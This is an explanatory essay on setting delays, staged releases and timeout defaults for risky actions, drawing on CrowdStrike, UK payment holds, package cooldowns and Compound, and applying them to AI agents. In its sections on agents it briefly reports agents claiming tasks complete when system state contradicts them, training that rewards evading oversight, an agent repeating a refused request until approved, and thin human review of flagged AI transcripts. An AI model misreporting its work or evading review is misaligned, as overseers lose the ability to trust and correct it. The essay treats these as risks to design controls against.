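On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

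The update contained new rules for spotting attacks. One rule required the security software to examine a 21st piece of data, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software had never tried to read it. The program that checked new rules was written as if all 21 pieces existed. Four earlier releases of this kind had worked, and CrowdStrike cites them as one reason it trusted the fifth.

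CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered the detection rules, which the company sent out quickly to keep up with attackers' changing methods.

Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the rules to 1% of the machines and waited an hour before sending them to the rest. If the crashes on those machines had led it to stop the release within the hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The table adds two cases in which the company takes 78 minutes to withdraw the update, as it did on the day.

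| Release plan | When the company stops it | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | After 78 minutes | 8.5 million |
| 1%, then everyone after an hour | Within the hour | 85,000 |
| 1%, then everyone after an hour | After 78 minutes | About 2 million |
| 1%, then 10% after an hour | After 78 minutes | About 260,000 |

These figures assume that the first 1% is a random sample of the machines that crashed, that all of them receive the update, and that in the later stages the update spreads at a steady rate over 78 minutes. If most machines collect an update as soon as it appears, the last two figures are too low. Either way, the wait has to be longer than the time the company needs to notice a fault and stop the release. A second small stage limits the damage if the first wait is too short.

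An hour would probably have been enough to see this fault. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a computer crashed the next time Windows sent the security software a certain kind of routine notification. But a crashed computer can't report its own crash, so the company would have had to watch for machines that suddenly lost contact. If it had relied on customer complaints, a failure in a release to 1% might have taken longer to notice than the global failure did.

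Other faults could pass the same test. If an update crashes one computer in 10,000, about eight or nine of the 85,000 will fail, which is hard to notice among ordinary crashes. A fault that fills the memory over a week won't appear within an hour. The choice of machines matters too. Hospitals should not be among the first to receive an untested update, but if their computers run unusual equipment, leaving them out means nobody sees how the update behaves on that equipment until a later stage.

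The wait also leaves the other 99% of machines without the new rules for an hour. On 19 July that would have done little harm, because the update was meant to gather data on possible new methods of attack. An update that blocks an attack already under way might justify shortening the wait to 10 minutes or skipping it. Banks that hold unusual payments, and programmers who wait before installing a new software package, face a similar choice about how long to wait.

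CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages, gathers data after each one, and withdraws an update if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. A company could introduce an AI agent the same way, for instance by letting it handle 1% of refunds for a week. Each later stage should depend on what people found in the earlier one, because a schedule that advances automatically only delays the full release.

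### Reversible first steps

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not help computers that had already crashed, because the update was easy to reverse only before a crash. To repair a crashed computer, staff had to start it in safe mode, a basic version of Windows, and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire. They had to do this by hand unless their company could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Five days later, more than 97% of the machines were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

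People can often split an action into a reversible first step and an irreversible second one. A bank can freeze an account before closing it. A security team that suspects a computer has malicious software can disconnect it from the network before wiping it, which also preserves evidence of what happened. An AI agent can write an email and leave it in the drafts folder. The first step takes effect immediately and may prevent most of the harm, while the reviewer gets time to decide on the second.

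The first step can still do damage. If a bank freezes an account by mistake, the customer may be unable to pay the rent on Friday, and unfreezing the account on Monday doesn't undo an eviction notice. A hospital may need the disconnected computer to read scans. An unsent email may contain a warning that someone needed that afternoon. Whoever designs the first step has to work out when it would cause irreversible harm, as well as when the action it postpones would.

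The time available to reverse an action is also limited, because other people and programs build on the result. Suppose an agent wrongly merges duplicate customer records at 10:00. At 10:05, staff can restore the morning's copy of the database and lose almost nothing. By 16:00, they have entered 300 new orders, which restoring the copy would erase. They would have to separate the records by hand instead, and even that becomes much harder after a week if the company keeps its copies for only seven days. The merger reaches its point of no return when one of these losses becomes unacceptable.

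An "undo" button can also be misleading. Some email programs offer one for up to 30 seconds after a person clicks "send", which works because the program hasn't sent the message yet. Once the message has reached the recipient, the sender can only ask them to ignore it.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that stopping and reversing will work for many agents. An automatic emergency stop needs a trigger, and designers may not foresee what an agent will do in a new situation. Rolling a system back requires a known safe state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. The EU's AI Act requires that people can stop high-risk systems in a safe state, where appropriate and proportionate, but Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume that this is technically feasible for agents. This is a good reason to identify irreversible actions before an agent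 starts work. The objection is less persuasive against the drafts folder, because people only need to control whether the agent can send, without predicting what it will write.

Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the same law. They argue that review afterwards is not enough for an irreversible action, such as a bank transfer or an email to an outsider, if it leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases they want confirmation beforehand, a way to undo the action where feasible, and limits that the company using the agent can adjust.

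### Continuing independent work

An agent that stops all work to wait for one answer loses time, and managers may respond by reviewing less. Nannini and colleagues propose control software that works out which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another. When a person needs to review an action, the software suspends only the work that needs that action's result.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent wants to change a tax rate, and a colleague needs 60 minutes to check it. The agent needs the new rate to recalculate the invoices, which takes 30 minutes, but not to sort receipts, which takes 60 minutes. If the agent stops completely during the review, it finishes after 60 + 30 + 60 = 150 minutes. If it sorts the receipts in the meantime, it finishes after 90 minutes, the same as without a review. The colleague gets an hour to think without delaying the work, though the review still takes up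 their time. If the check takes two hours, the agent runs out of independent work and finishes an hour late.

Independent actions are hard to identify. Two purchases of €6,000 each may share no data, but if the budget is €10,000, approving one should stop the other. Conditions can also change during the review. Nannini and colleagues want the software to check suspended actions against current data before it releases them. If a reviewer approves a purchase at €500 and the price has since risen to €900, the approval should no longer count.

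The agent's account of its work is a poor basis for these checks. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system contradicted them. They also warn that training can reward agents for evading oversight, so the controls need to be outside the agent. The software that suspends work should therefore check the accounting system's records for finished tasks rather than ask the agent.

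The proposal comes from a legal analysis whose authors report no trial of it. They believe the law requires choosing the right level of human review for each individual action, and they write that no existing system does this. A company could start with a cruder version by manually listing the few actions that must wait and the work that depends on them.

### Reviewing the decisions that later work rests on

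Reichel and colleagues distinguish the speed of software development (output per unit of time) from its pace (how that speed is distributed over time). By "deliberate pacing", they mean adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people have a chance to intervene. A team might let an agent write routine code without interruption but stop it before it chooses a database, because much of the later code will depend on that choice.

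Such a stop is worthwhile if it takes less time, on average, than the later review work it prevents. Suppose a developer needs 15 minutes to review the choice of database before the agent builds anything. Without that review, the developer discovers a bad choice only after spending 10 minutes reviewing each of the agent's 20 components. The agent can rebuild them quickly, but the developer has to spend another 200 minutes reviewing the new versions. If early review always catches a bad choice, it saves time on average when more than 7.5% of such choices are bad (15 ÷ 200). If the developer knows too little at that stage and catches only half of them, the threshold rises to 15%.

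This saves human time, which is likely to make up a growing share of the work as agents write code faster. The saving also depends on where the mistake is. Reichel and colleagues point out that people who check the requirements early can keep a misunderstanding from spreading into the design and the code. Reviewing the finished code can't always make up for requirements that missed what users needed, because the code may do exactly what the requirements specify.

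These percentages are not a guide to real projects. Reichel and colleagues present deliberate pacing as a vision, and its benefits for agents remain untested. They plan to interview developers and record them at work. They consider controlled experiments across whole projects too laborious until there is evidence that a method works, so they also plan to use project records and simulations. Meanwhile, a team can record how often it reverses an agent's early choices and how much reviewing it repeats.

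### Limiting the rate of action

A limit on how many actions an agent can take per minute reduces the harm it can do before someone stops it. If an agent wrongly deletes 1,000 files a minute and people need 10 minutes to notice and stop it, they lose 10,000 files. With a limit of 20 a minute, they lose 200. But a legitimate request to delete 10,000 old files would then take more than eight hours, so a company might let a person raise the limit for a particular job.

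A rate limit fails when one action is enough to do the harm, such as deleting the whole database or paying a €1 million invoice. Payments therefore need a limit on their total value as well as their number. The limit also has to cover all the agents on the same system combined, since 50 agents limited to 20 deletions a minute each can still delete 1,000 files a minute.

Comparing an agent's actions with the request that started them can make a fault easier to spot. At Knight Capital, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order. A cap of 1,000 trades per order would have limited the total to 212,000 and given staff a reason to look at each order that reached it. It would also have interrupted any genuine order that needed more than 1,000 trades, so Knight would have had to set the cap using its own trading records.

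## Set the length of a hold

Every minute of a hold costs something, and after a while each minute catches fewer errors than the one before. For a hold of length T, the expected loss from one action is:

L(T) = pH(1 − D(T)) + C(T)

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong and H is the harm it would do, so pH is the expected harm without review. D(T) is the detection curve, which a company can measure by hiding known errors among real cases, and C(T) is the wait cost. A longer hold reduces the first term and increases the second. Extending the hold is worthwhile until the expected harm prevented by one more minute equals the wait cost added by that minute.

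### A suspicious payment

Suppose a bank's software flags payments of £5,000, of which 4% are fraudulent. Without a hold, the expected loss is £200 per payment. Given enough time, staff can recognise 70% of the frauds, and their detection curve for a hold of T hours is D(T) = 0.7(1 − e^(−T/2)). Each hour of delay costs £2, for instance in late fees and calls from annoyed customers.

The slope of this curve is 0.35e^(−T/2) per hour. At the start, review therefore prevents fraud at a rate of £70 an hour (200 × 0.35), and the rate halves about every 1.4 hours. The hold should end when the rate has fallen to £2 an hour:

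70e^(−T/2) = 2, so T = 2 ln 35 ≈ 7.1 hours

| Hold | Frauds caught | Remaining fraud loss | Wait cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | £200 | £0 | £200 |
| 1 hour | 28% | £145 | £2 | £147 |
| 4 hours | 61% | £79 | £8 | £87 |
| 7.1 hours | 68% | £64 | £14 | £78 |
| 24 hours | 70% | £60 | £48 | £108 |
| 72 hours | 70% | £60 | £144 | £204 |

A hold of 7.1 hours cuts the expected loss from £200 to about £78. A hold of 72 hours is slightly worse than none, because it catches almost nothing in the last 60 hours or so.

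The bank doesn't need precise figures to get close to the best result. Holds of 5 and 10 hours both give an expected loss of about £81. If the bank doubles its estimate of the fraud rate, the best hold grows by only 1.4 hours.

When fraud is rare enough, no hold is worthwhile. In this example, even the first minute of a hold costs more than the losses it prevents if p is below about 0.11%, because 0.35 × £5,000 × p is then less than £2 an hour.

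That test works only because this detection curve is steepest at the start. If staff must make a 6-minute call to a supplier, the first 5 minutes catch nothing, and a manager who judged the hold minute by minute would end it too early. The bank should therefore also compare the expected loss for the whole hold with the expected loss with no hold. It should make the same comparison when reviewers are scarce. If each payment waits 3 hours before anyone opens it, the best hold is 10.1 hours and the expected loss is about £84.

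### When waiting costs more

The best hold gets shorter as the wait cost rises. With the rest of the example unchanged, the results are:

| Wait cost per hour | Best hold | Frauds caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 7.1 hours | 68% | £78 |
| £10 | 3.9 hours | 60% | £119 |
| £20 | 2.5 hours | 50% | £150 |
| £70 or more | None | 0% | £200 |

Many delays don't cost a steady amount per hour. Suppose the £5,000 is the deposit on a flat, and the buyer loses another £1,000 if it arrives more than five hours late. A hold of 7.1 hours would bring the expected loss above £1,000, while a hold of just under five hours would keep it at about £81. In a case like this, the bank gains more by asking the customer when the money has to arrive than by refining its detection curve.

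If the bank can tell risky payments from safe ones, it should vary the length of the hold. Suppose nine in ten flagged payments have a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent and the rest have a 39.1% chance, so the average is still 4%. The bank should release the first group immediately and hold the second for 11.7 hours. This reduces the expected loss from £78 to £66 per payment and the average wait from 7.1 hours to 1.2.

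### Four business days or ten seconds

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment if they suspect that a fraudster tricked the customer into making it. The government described this as a delay of up to 72 hours, but those hours come on top of the previous limit, which was the end of the next business day, according to Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*. Banks can now wait until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order before they process or refuse the payment, according to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. A bank could hold a payment ordered on a Friday until the following Thursday.

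The bank may hold a payment past the end of the next business day only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by then. The FCA warns that an unusual payment is not necessarily a suspicious one. The bank may use the remaining days only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. It must release the payment as soon as it has established that it should, rather than wait for the fourth day.

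Early release makes a long limit much cheaper. In the worked example, every payment waited until the end of the hold. If staff could clear half of them as genuine after one hour, each later hour would cost an average of only £1 per flagged payment. The best limit would rise to 8.5 hours, and the expected loss would fall to about £72. Four business days would be far too long as a standard wait, but it may therefore be a sensible maximum for the rare case in which nobody can reach the customer.

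The European Union has set a much shorter limit for instant payments. Since October 2025, a 2024 regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer euro transfers that arrive within 10 seconds, at any hour. Based on the detection curve above, staff would catch about one fraud in a thousand in that time, so checks have to run automatically or take place before the customer sends the order. Banks must compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer approves the payment, and they must let customers set a limit on instant transfers. These checks help against a false account name or a very large transfer, but they do little for someone who willingly sends a modest sum to a fraudster's account under the correct name.

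The two rules are less contradictory than they look from the numbers alone. Most British transfers also arrive almost immediately, and a bank needs a reason to use the longer hold. The important difference is whether a bank that has become suspicious can delay the transfer to ask a question.

### Has the British delay worked?

No published evaluation isolates the effect of the British delay. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's payments regulator, studied scams in which people are tricked into sending money themselves. From October 2024, the monthly value of these scams over Britain's main instant payment system was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But Frontier Economics excluded the delayed-payments law from its evaluation, and it credits much of the fall to another rule that began in the same month,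 which requires banks to reimburse victims. Banks responded with measures including payment holds, warnings and specialist fraud teams, so nobody can tell how much the holds contributed.

Other figures show losses rising. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* reports that losses to these scams reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to the banks' trade association, UK Finance. The figures disagree partly because they date scams differently. LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* explains that Frontier Economics counted scams when they happened, while UK Finance counts them when a bank closes the claim, so an old scam can appear as a new loss. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because losses from purchase scams also rose by 24%, and people usually notice fairly soon when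 goods they paid for don't arrive.

The reporting delays also show that victims of investment and romance scams won't discover the truth by themselves during a four-day hold. Frontier Economics cites evidence that investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to come to light, and UK Finance says that victims of romance scams can make around 10 payments before they realise. For these victims, the detection curve rises only if someone at the bank contacts them and changes their mind.

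Even refusing the payment may not save the money. Some respondents told the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may react by paying through another bank. The FCA's guidance allows the bank to try to talk the customer out of this. When a bank measures its detection curve, it should therefore follow up after a refusal and count the fraud as caught only if the customer keeps the money.

The FCA expects banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, its value, and whether they completed or refused it. These records could show whether staff catch anything on the third and fourth days that they missed on the first two. But a payment that staff cleared may turn out a year later to be fraudulent, and a payment they refused may have been genuine. A bank would need to follow up both kinds to know how much good the holds did.

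### Who pays for the delay

Whoever sets the hold often doesn't bear all of its costs. British banks have to reimburse many fraud victims, and the receiving bank pays half. But the FCA says a bank that delays a genuine payment owes the customer only the interest and charges that directly result. It doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses an investment, for example.

This gives banks a reason to hold payments for too long. Suppose the bank in the example bears the whole fraud loss but only 20p of the £2 hourly wait cost. The hold that minimises its own costs is then 11.7 hours instead of 7.1. The longer hold raises the total loss only modestly, from about £78 to £84, but it lowers the bank's costs and raises its customers' costs. Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024) reported that payment firms feared unintended consequences from the British power before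 there were any results. One concern in the FCA's consultation was that a shop might assume a delayed payment had failed and keep the goods, and the money would then leave the customer's account days later.

*Fraud check delays well worth the inconvenience, says Banking Ombudsman* (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, 2026) describes a New Zealand case involving a much larger sum. A customer wanted to transfer $500,000 to buy gold, and his bank refused while it checked for a scam. He later said the exchange rate had changed during the delay and made the gold more expensive. The scheme found that the bank was entitled to check and did not uphold his complaint about the delay, but he accepted $1,500 from the bank for the way it had explained the delay.

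A 1% rise would have cost this customer $5,000. But the rate could also have fallen, and a customer who saves money because of a delay has no reason to complain. When a price is as likely to fall as to rise, the average wait cost is close to zero, though an individual customer can lose thousands. A bank that estimated its wait cost from complaints alone would overestimate it and make its holds too short.

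### Waiting before installing new software

Most software includes packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a malicious version, which thousands of computers may install automatically. One defence is a waiting period, often called a cooldown, during which a company's tools ignore each new version. Willison (2026) lists seven installation tools that added or improved a cooldown setting between September 2025 and February 2026.

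The detection curve here is the share of malicious releases found by a given age. The table's times for the first two attacks come from Datadog, a software monitoring company, and those for the other three come from eranation, a commenter on the forum Hacker News.

| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Would a 1-day wait have helped? | Would a 7-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
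| s1ngularity | About 4 hours | Yes | Yes |
| ua-parser-js | Hours | Yes | Yes |
| node-ipc | Days | Probably not | Probably |
| event-stream | More than two months | No | No |

Most of the benefit comes in the first day. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that a one-day hold would have prevented any effect from the recent attacks it reviewed. Recommended lengths still vary widely. ReversingLabs, a security company, quotes an expert who says that 12 hours would have blocked most of the damage from the Axios attack. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* suggests 24 or 48 hours for automatic updates. In *Package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) uses seven days as a baseline and considers two hours too short. A two-hour hold would have ended about an hour before anyone discovered the Axios attack.

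A seven-day wait before installing updates can make sense even if the last six days catch few malicious packages, because delaying most updates does little harm. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) defends a one-week wait on the grounds that few developers need a version that came out yesterday. The evidence for any particular length is weaker than it looks, though, because detection times are known only for attacks that someone has found. If some malicious packages are still undiscovered after a year, the share caught within any given wait is lower than the published cases suggest.

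### If everyone waits

If every company waits seven days, malicious code might sit unnoticed for seven days and then reach everyone at once. In a Hacker News thread that began with a comment by eranation, one user asked who would detect an attack on the first day. Another replied that attacks are usually discovered by tools that scan the registry or by package authors who notice that someone has taken over their account, rather than by people who check what they have installed.

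The reply is convincing for attacks like the one on Axios, which a scanner can find without waiting for victims, but less convincing for code that does nothing suspicious until it runs in a particular place. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after noticing that logins on a test version of Linux took about half a second too long. If nobody had installed that version early, scanners might have missed the back door.

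Some people will always install early, by choice or because they have never heard of waiting periods. According to eranation, 334 people downloaded a malicious version of a tool from the password manager Bitwarden. A better arrangement would have volunteers or registries run new versions on isolated machines that hold no passwords or customer data. Their tests could expose more malicious versions before a hold ends, without making anyone an accidental victim.

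A waiting period also fails when the attacker changes something that already looks old. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* distinguishes the 2026 attack on Trivy, a security scanner, from the attack on Axios. The Trivy attackers replaced code behind existing version labels, so a tool that checked only the age of the label would not have waited. To prevent this, a company can record a fingerprint of the exact code it has approved and reject anything that doesn't match.

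### Urgent fixes

A new version of a package may fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the new version is malicious, in which case installing it would cost £500,000. Even a perfect review would save only £50 on average. If the flaw in the old version carries a 2% daily chance of the same loss, each day of waiting costs an average of £10,000. The company should install the fix at once, or switch off the affected feature while it checks.

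Many tools let companies exempt trusted packages from the wait, but a package can be trustworthy for years until someone steals its author's password. Axios was one of npm's most widely used packages, so it would have been a natural candidate for exemption. It is safer to exempt a single version after an independent security notice has identified it as a fix. The version's own description isn't enough, because an attacker could label malicious code "urgent security fix".

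Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects to treating every new release as equally suspicious. It proposes examining each release for unusual behaviour and holding only those that raise concern. Sonatype sells a product that does this, but the argument is sound, and it also supports sorting payments by risk. But a release that the product misclassifies as normal gets no hold. A company could combine the two methods by holding every routine release for a day and suspicious ones until a person has looked at them.

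### When the repair has to wait too

Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its COMP token vote on changes to those programs. In 2021 a change took about seven days: two for inspection, three for the vote and two more before it took effect. The delay let users read the new code and withdraw their money before a bad change took effect.

At the end of September 2021, a faulty change to Compound took effect and let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any repair would have to go through the seven-day process. About 280,000 tokens, worth more than $80 million, were at risk. On 3 October, before a repair could take effect, someone used a function that anyone could call to move about 200,000 more tokens, worth nearly $70 million,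 into the faulty program.

Compound used the same seven-day hold for the faulty change and its repair, although the costs of waiting were very different. The fault wasn't found during the first hold, so review evidently had a low chance of catching this kind of error in that time. The second hold delayed the repair when each day of waiting could cost millions.

Letting repairs skip the hold would have been dangerous, because a thief could present a malicious change as a repair. Compound already had a safer method for some other functions. A "pause guardian", chosen by the token holders, could immediately stop new loans, for example, but only a vote could restart them. The guardian could not stop users from withdrawing money or repaying loans, so even a corrupt guardian could do only limited damage. If the guardian had also been able to pause COMP payments, it could have stopped them on the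 first day and left the voters a week to agree on a repair.

### Stop quickly, release slowly

A good general rule is to let people stop a system quickly but require more evidence to restart it, because leaving a faulty system running can cost much more than stopping a working one. Suppose a faulty ordering system loses £20,000 an hour and a stopped one loses £500 an hour in missed sales. Stopping it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 2.5% (500 ÷ 20,000), so a plausible alarm is enough reason to stop it.

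The same threshold justifies a slow restart. Suppose the chance of a fault after an alarm is 50%, and staff run a check that a fault-free system always passes and a faulty one passes one time in ten. If the system passes, the chance of a fault is still about 9%, well above the threshold. Passing a second, independent check of the same kind would bring it down to about 1%, and the company could restart. A fixed delay with no checks would leave the chance at 50%, so a slow restart means waiting for enough evidence, which may take ten minutes or a week.

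For the same reason, stopping a system should require fewer permissions than restarting it. At Knight Capital, even a five-minute search for a manager who could authorise disconnection would have cost around $50 million. A company can let any trained employee press the stop button and require two people to approve the restart. It should also protect employees who stop the system unnecessarily, or staff will wait until they are certain something is wrong.

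The rule doesn't work when stopping does serious harm. A hospital can't switch off a ventilator while engineers investigate a strange reading, because the patient may die within minutes. In the Iberian blackout, disconnecting power stations to protect them made the collapse worse. Halting Compound's forced repayment of risky loans during a fall in prices could leave lenders with debts that nobody can repay.

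In such cases, engineers must decide in advance what "stop" means. For the ventilator, it could mean moving the patient to a backup machine or a hand-operated pump, and for a power station, staying connected as long as its equipment can safely withstand the voltage. Where no harmless alternative exists, the system needs stronger evidence before it stops as well as before it restarts. If stopping costs £15,000 an hour and the fault costs £20,000, the threshold for stopping rises from 2.5% to 75%.

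An easy stop also lets attackers and pranksters disrupt the system. If anyone on the internet could pause a payment system, someone would soon do it for fun or to demand money. The company should let only people it can identify stop the system, and review each stop afterwards. Frequent needless stops are a reason to improve the alarm or the training before making the button harder to reach.

### Agents waiting for people

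AI agents that ask for approval can spend most of a session waiting for a person. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude sessions at the company are "around 80% idly waiting for human input" (quoted in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, the figure covers interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns. It does not include agents that work for hours without asking anyone.

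Pistillo and colleagues argue that human steps hold companies back more as they automate the rest. Suppose a session lasts 10 hours, 8 of them spent waiting for a person. An agent that works twice as fast shortens the session to 9 hours, while a person who replies twice as fast shortens it to 6. As agents get faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the session, so a company that competes on speed has more reason to stop asking them. Pistillo and colleagues fear that this pressure will eventually lead companies to remove people from safety decisions too.

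Idle time is a poor measure of how long people spend on review. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses recorded coding sessions, found that waiting for human replies made up 91.6% of the sessions' total length, mainly because of a few very long gaps. The median reply took about 86 seconds, but the average was around 40 minutes. One reply in ten took longer than about 15 minutes, and one in a hundred took longer than 11 hours. Many of the longest gaps were probably nights, weekends or abandoned projects rather than careful review.

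If no reply had taken longer than 15 minutes, the average wait would have fallen from about 40 minutes to less than 15. People who already answered that quickly would have had as much time to think as before. A company that wants faster agents should start with the questions nobody sees, for instance by sending them to a colleague who is at work. Cutting the typical reply from 86 seconds to 40 would save less than a minute per question and might leave people too little time to read what they are approving.

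The harm from a long wait also depends on whether anyone needs the result. An agent that waits overnight for permission to tidy old code may delay nothing important, while one that waits an hour for permission to repair a failed payment system can keep a shop from taking payments during its busiest hour. Measuring the harm requires finding out what was late because of the wait, which can't be determined from the number of hours the agent sat idle.

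AI companies and banks have opposite incentives when they set the length of a hold. A bank may pay for the fraud it misses but loses little when a customer has to wait. A company racing to build better AI bears all the losses from its own delays, but other people may suffer much of the harm if an agent breaks into their systems or the company releases an unsafe model. The company would then choose holds that are too short, even with an accurate detection curve. A rule that made it pay for harm to outsiders would lengthen the hold that is best for the company, but only for harms that it expects and could afford to pay for.

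For agents, as for payments, the length of a hold should depend on the action. A team could let an agent edit a draft without waiting, hold a change to the customer database for up to 15 minutes, and hold a request to delete the database until someone approves it. If people answered approval requests as quickly as they answered messages in the recorded sessions, about one in ten database changes would get no reply within 15 minutes.

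## Choose what happens when nobody answers

If an agent asks permission to change a customer database and nobody replies within 15 minutes, it can make the change, drop it, put the system into a state where waiting does no harm, or ask someone else. If the designer doesn't choose a default, the system will still have one, which is often to wait forever.

| Default at expiry | Error it favours | Poor choice when |
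|---|---|---|
| Carry out the action | Wrong actions take effect | A wrong action does serious or irreversible harm |
| Cancel the action | Good actions don't happen | Doing nothing is dangerous |
| Enter a safe state | Needless interruptions | The state is harmful or can't last |
| Pass the decision to someone else | Late decisions | Time is short or the next person knows less |

### The same silence, opposite results

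Suppose a company's software prepares 100 supplier payments of £5,000 each on a Friday afternoon, and the only clerk who reviews them has gone home ill. Four of the payments are fraudulent. If the software waits for approval, it pays nobody, and the company owes 96 genuine suppliers a late fee of £50 each, or £4,800 in total. If the software pays unless someone vetoes, all 100 payments go out, and the company loses £20,000 to fraud. When the clerk answers every request, the two arrangements give the same results, so the company may not notice the difference until the clerk is ill.

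With these costs, paying by default is cheaper only if fewer than about 1% of the unanswered payments are fraudulent. Fraud may be more common among unanswered payments than among all payments, because a clerk who approves the easy ones first may run out of time before reaching the doubtful ones.

Silence is also a poor sign of consent, because the clerk may be absent or still thinking. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, point out that software that sends a question by email may be unable to detect whether the person has read it. An "I'm looking at this" button helps. If someone has pressed it, an answer is probably coming and the system can wait longer. Otherwise, the system should try another person while there is still time.

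### When each default goes wrong

Carrying out the action when nobody answers suits cases where the system is usually right and people can undo its mistakes. For example, a staged software release can move on to the next group of machines unless someone objects. This default is a bad choice against an adversary, because a thief who knows that a payment goes out after an hour without an answer can request it at 3 a.m.

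Cancelling an unanswered request suits payments, deletions and missile launches. It is wrong when the action was needed, as when a hospital's software drops an order for antibiotics because no doctor approved it in time. The system also has to tell the person who asked that it cancelled the request, or they may assume it went through. An agent can also ask again after a cancellation. If a tired reviewer wrongly approves a bad request 5% of the time, an agent that repeats it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting it approved. The system should count repeated requests as one and show the reviewer the earlier refusals.

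A safe state is often better than either of these. If the operator of the chemical tank doesn't answer, the control software can close the inlet valve so that the tank stops filling and the operator can take an hour to find the fault. If the alarm was false, the plant loses production unnecessarily. Some safe states don't last. A drone that hovers while it waits for instructions may have only enough battery for 12 minutes, so it needs another default, such as landing, before the battery runs out. Other safe states do harm elsewhere, as the disconnected power stations did in Spain.

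A system that passes an unanswered request to someone else still needs a default, since the next person may not answer either. Suppose a system has 30 minutes and gives three people 10 minutes each. If each answers 70% of the time, independently of the others, nobody answers in 2.7% of cases. But if a sound judgment takes 12 minutes, none of the three has enough time to make one. The system could instead ask all three at once and give each the full 30 minutes. That would interrupt three people for one decision, and each might leave it to the others. The next person may also know less about the case. For example, a night manager who has never worked with a database may approve a change to it just to get rid of the request.

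Defaults can matter more than reviewers when machines produce far more cases than people can read. Using Anthropic's published figures, Pistillo and colleagues report that the company's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that staff read about 50 of them after other software filters the flags. For the other 99,950 or so, the software's judgment is in effect final.

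### An office assistant with a five-minute limit

Scerri and colleagues learned how badly a simple default can work by using one themselves. At the University of Southern California, they built Electric Elves, a system that gave each researcher a software assistant named Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Most often, it had to decide whether its user would get to a meeting on time.

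The first version learned from users' past choices when to decide by itself and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted time at the meeting waiting for news from an assistant whose user had not replied.

The researchers then added a time limit. If the user had not replied after five minutes, Friday made the decision. This worked better, but some of the decisions were terrible once the assistants began to run around the clock. One assistant had to decide when the five minutes ran out, and it cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give.

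A five-minute limit was reasonable for some questions but far too short for others. On average, users at their desks answered in five minutes, those with a handheld device in an hour, and those deciding whether to give a presentation in about two days. If the chance of an answer stays constant from minute to minute, as the researchers assume, 63% of users at their desks would answer within the limit, compared with 8% of those with a handheld device and about 0.2% of those deciding on a presentation. Friday would therefore make nearly all the presentation decisions itself, even though it asked the user first.

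Friday could also postpone a meeting to give its user more time. One assistant postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly following a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. One longer postponement would have been much less annoying.

### When to take the decision back

Scerri and colleagues built a model to replace the fixed limit. It has four parts: how good each decision-maker's choice is likely to be, how likely the person is to answer at each moment, how much harm the delay does, and how much harm comes from arranging more time. They wanted to compare strategies such as deciding at once, asking and waiting, or asking and later taking control back.

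The value of letting the machine decide at once is:

U(now) = Qm(0) − C(0)

Qm(t) is the expected value of the machine's decision at time t, including the cost of its possible mistakes. C(t) is the wait cost, as in the payment example. If the machine asks a person and waits for as long as it takes, the value is:

U(wait) = ∫₀ᵈ P(t)[Qp(t) − C(t)]dt + ∫ᵈ^∞ P(t)[Qp(t) − C(d)]dt

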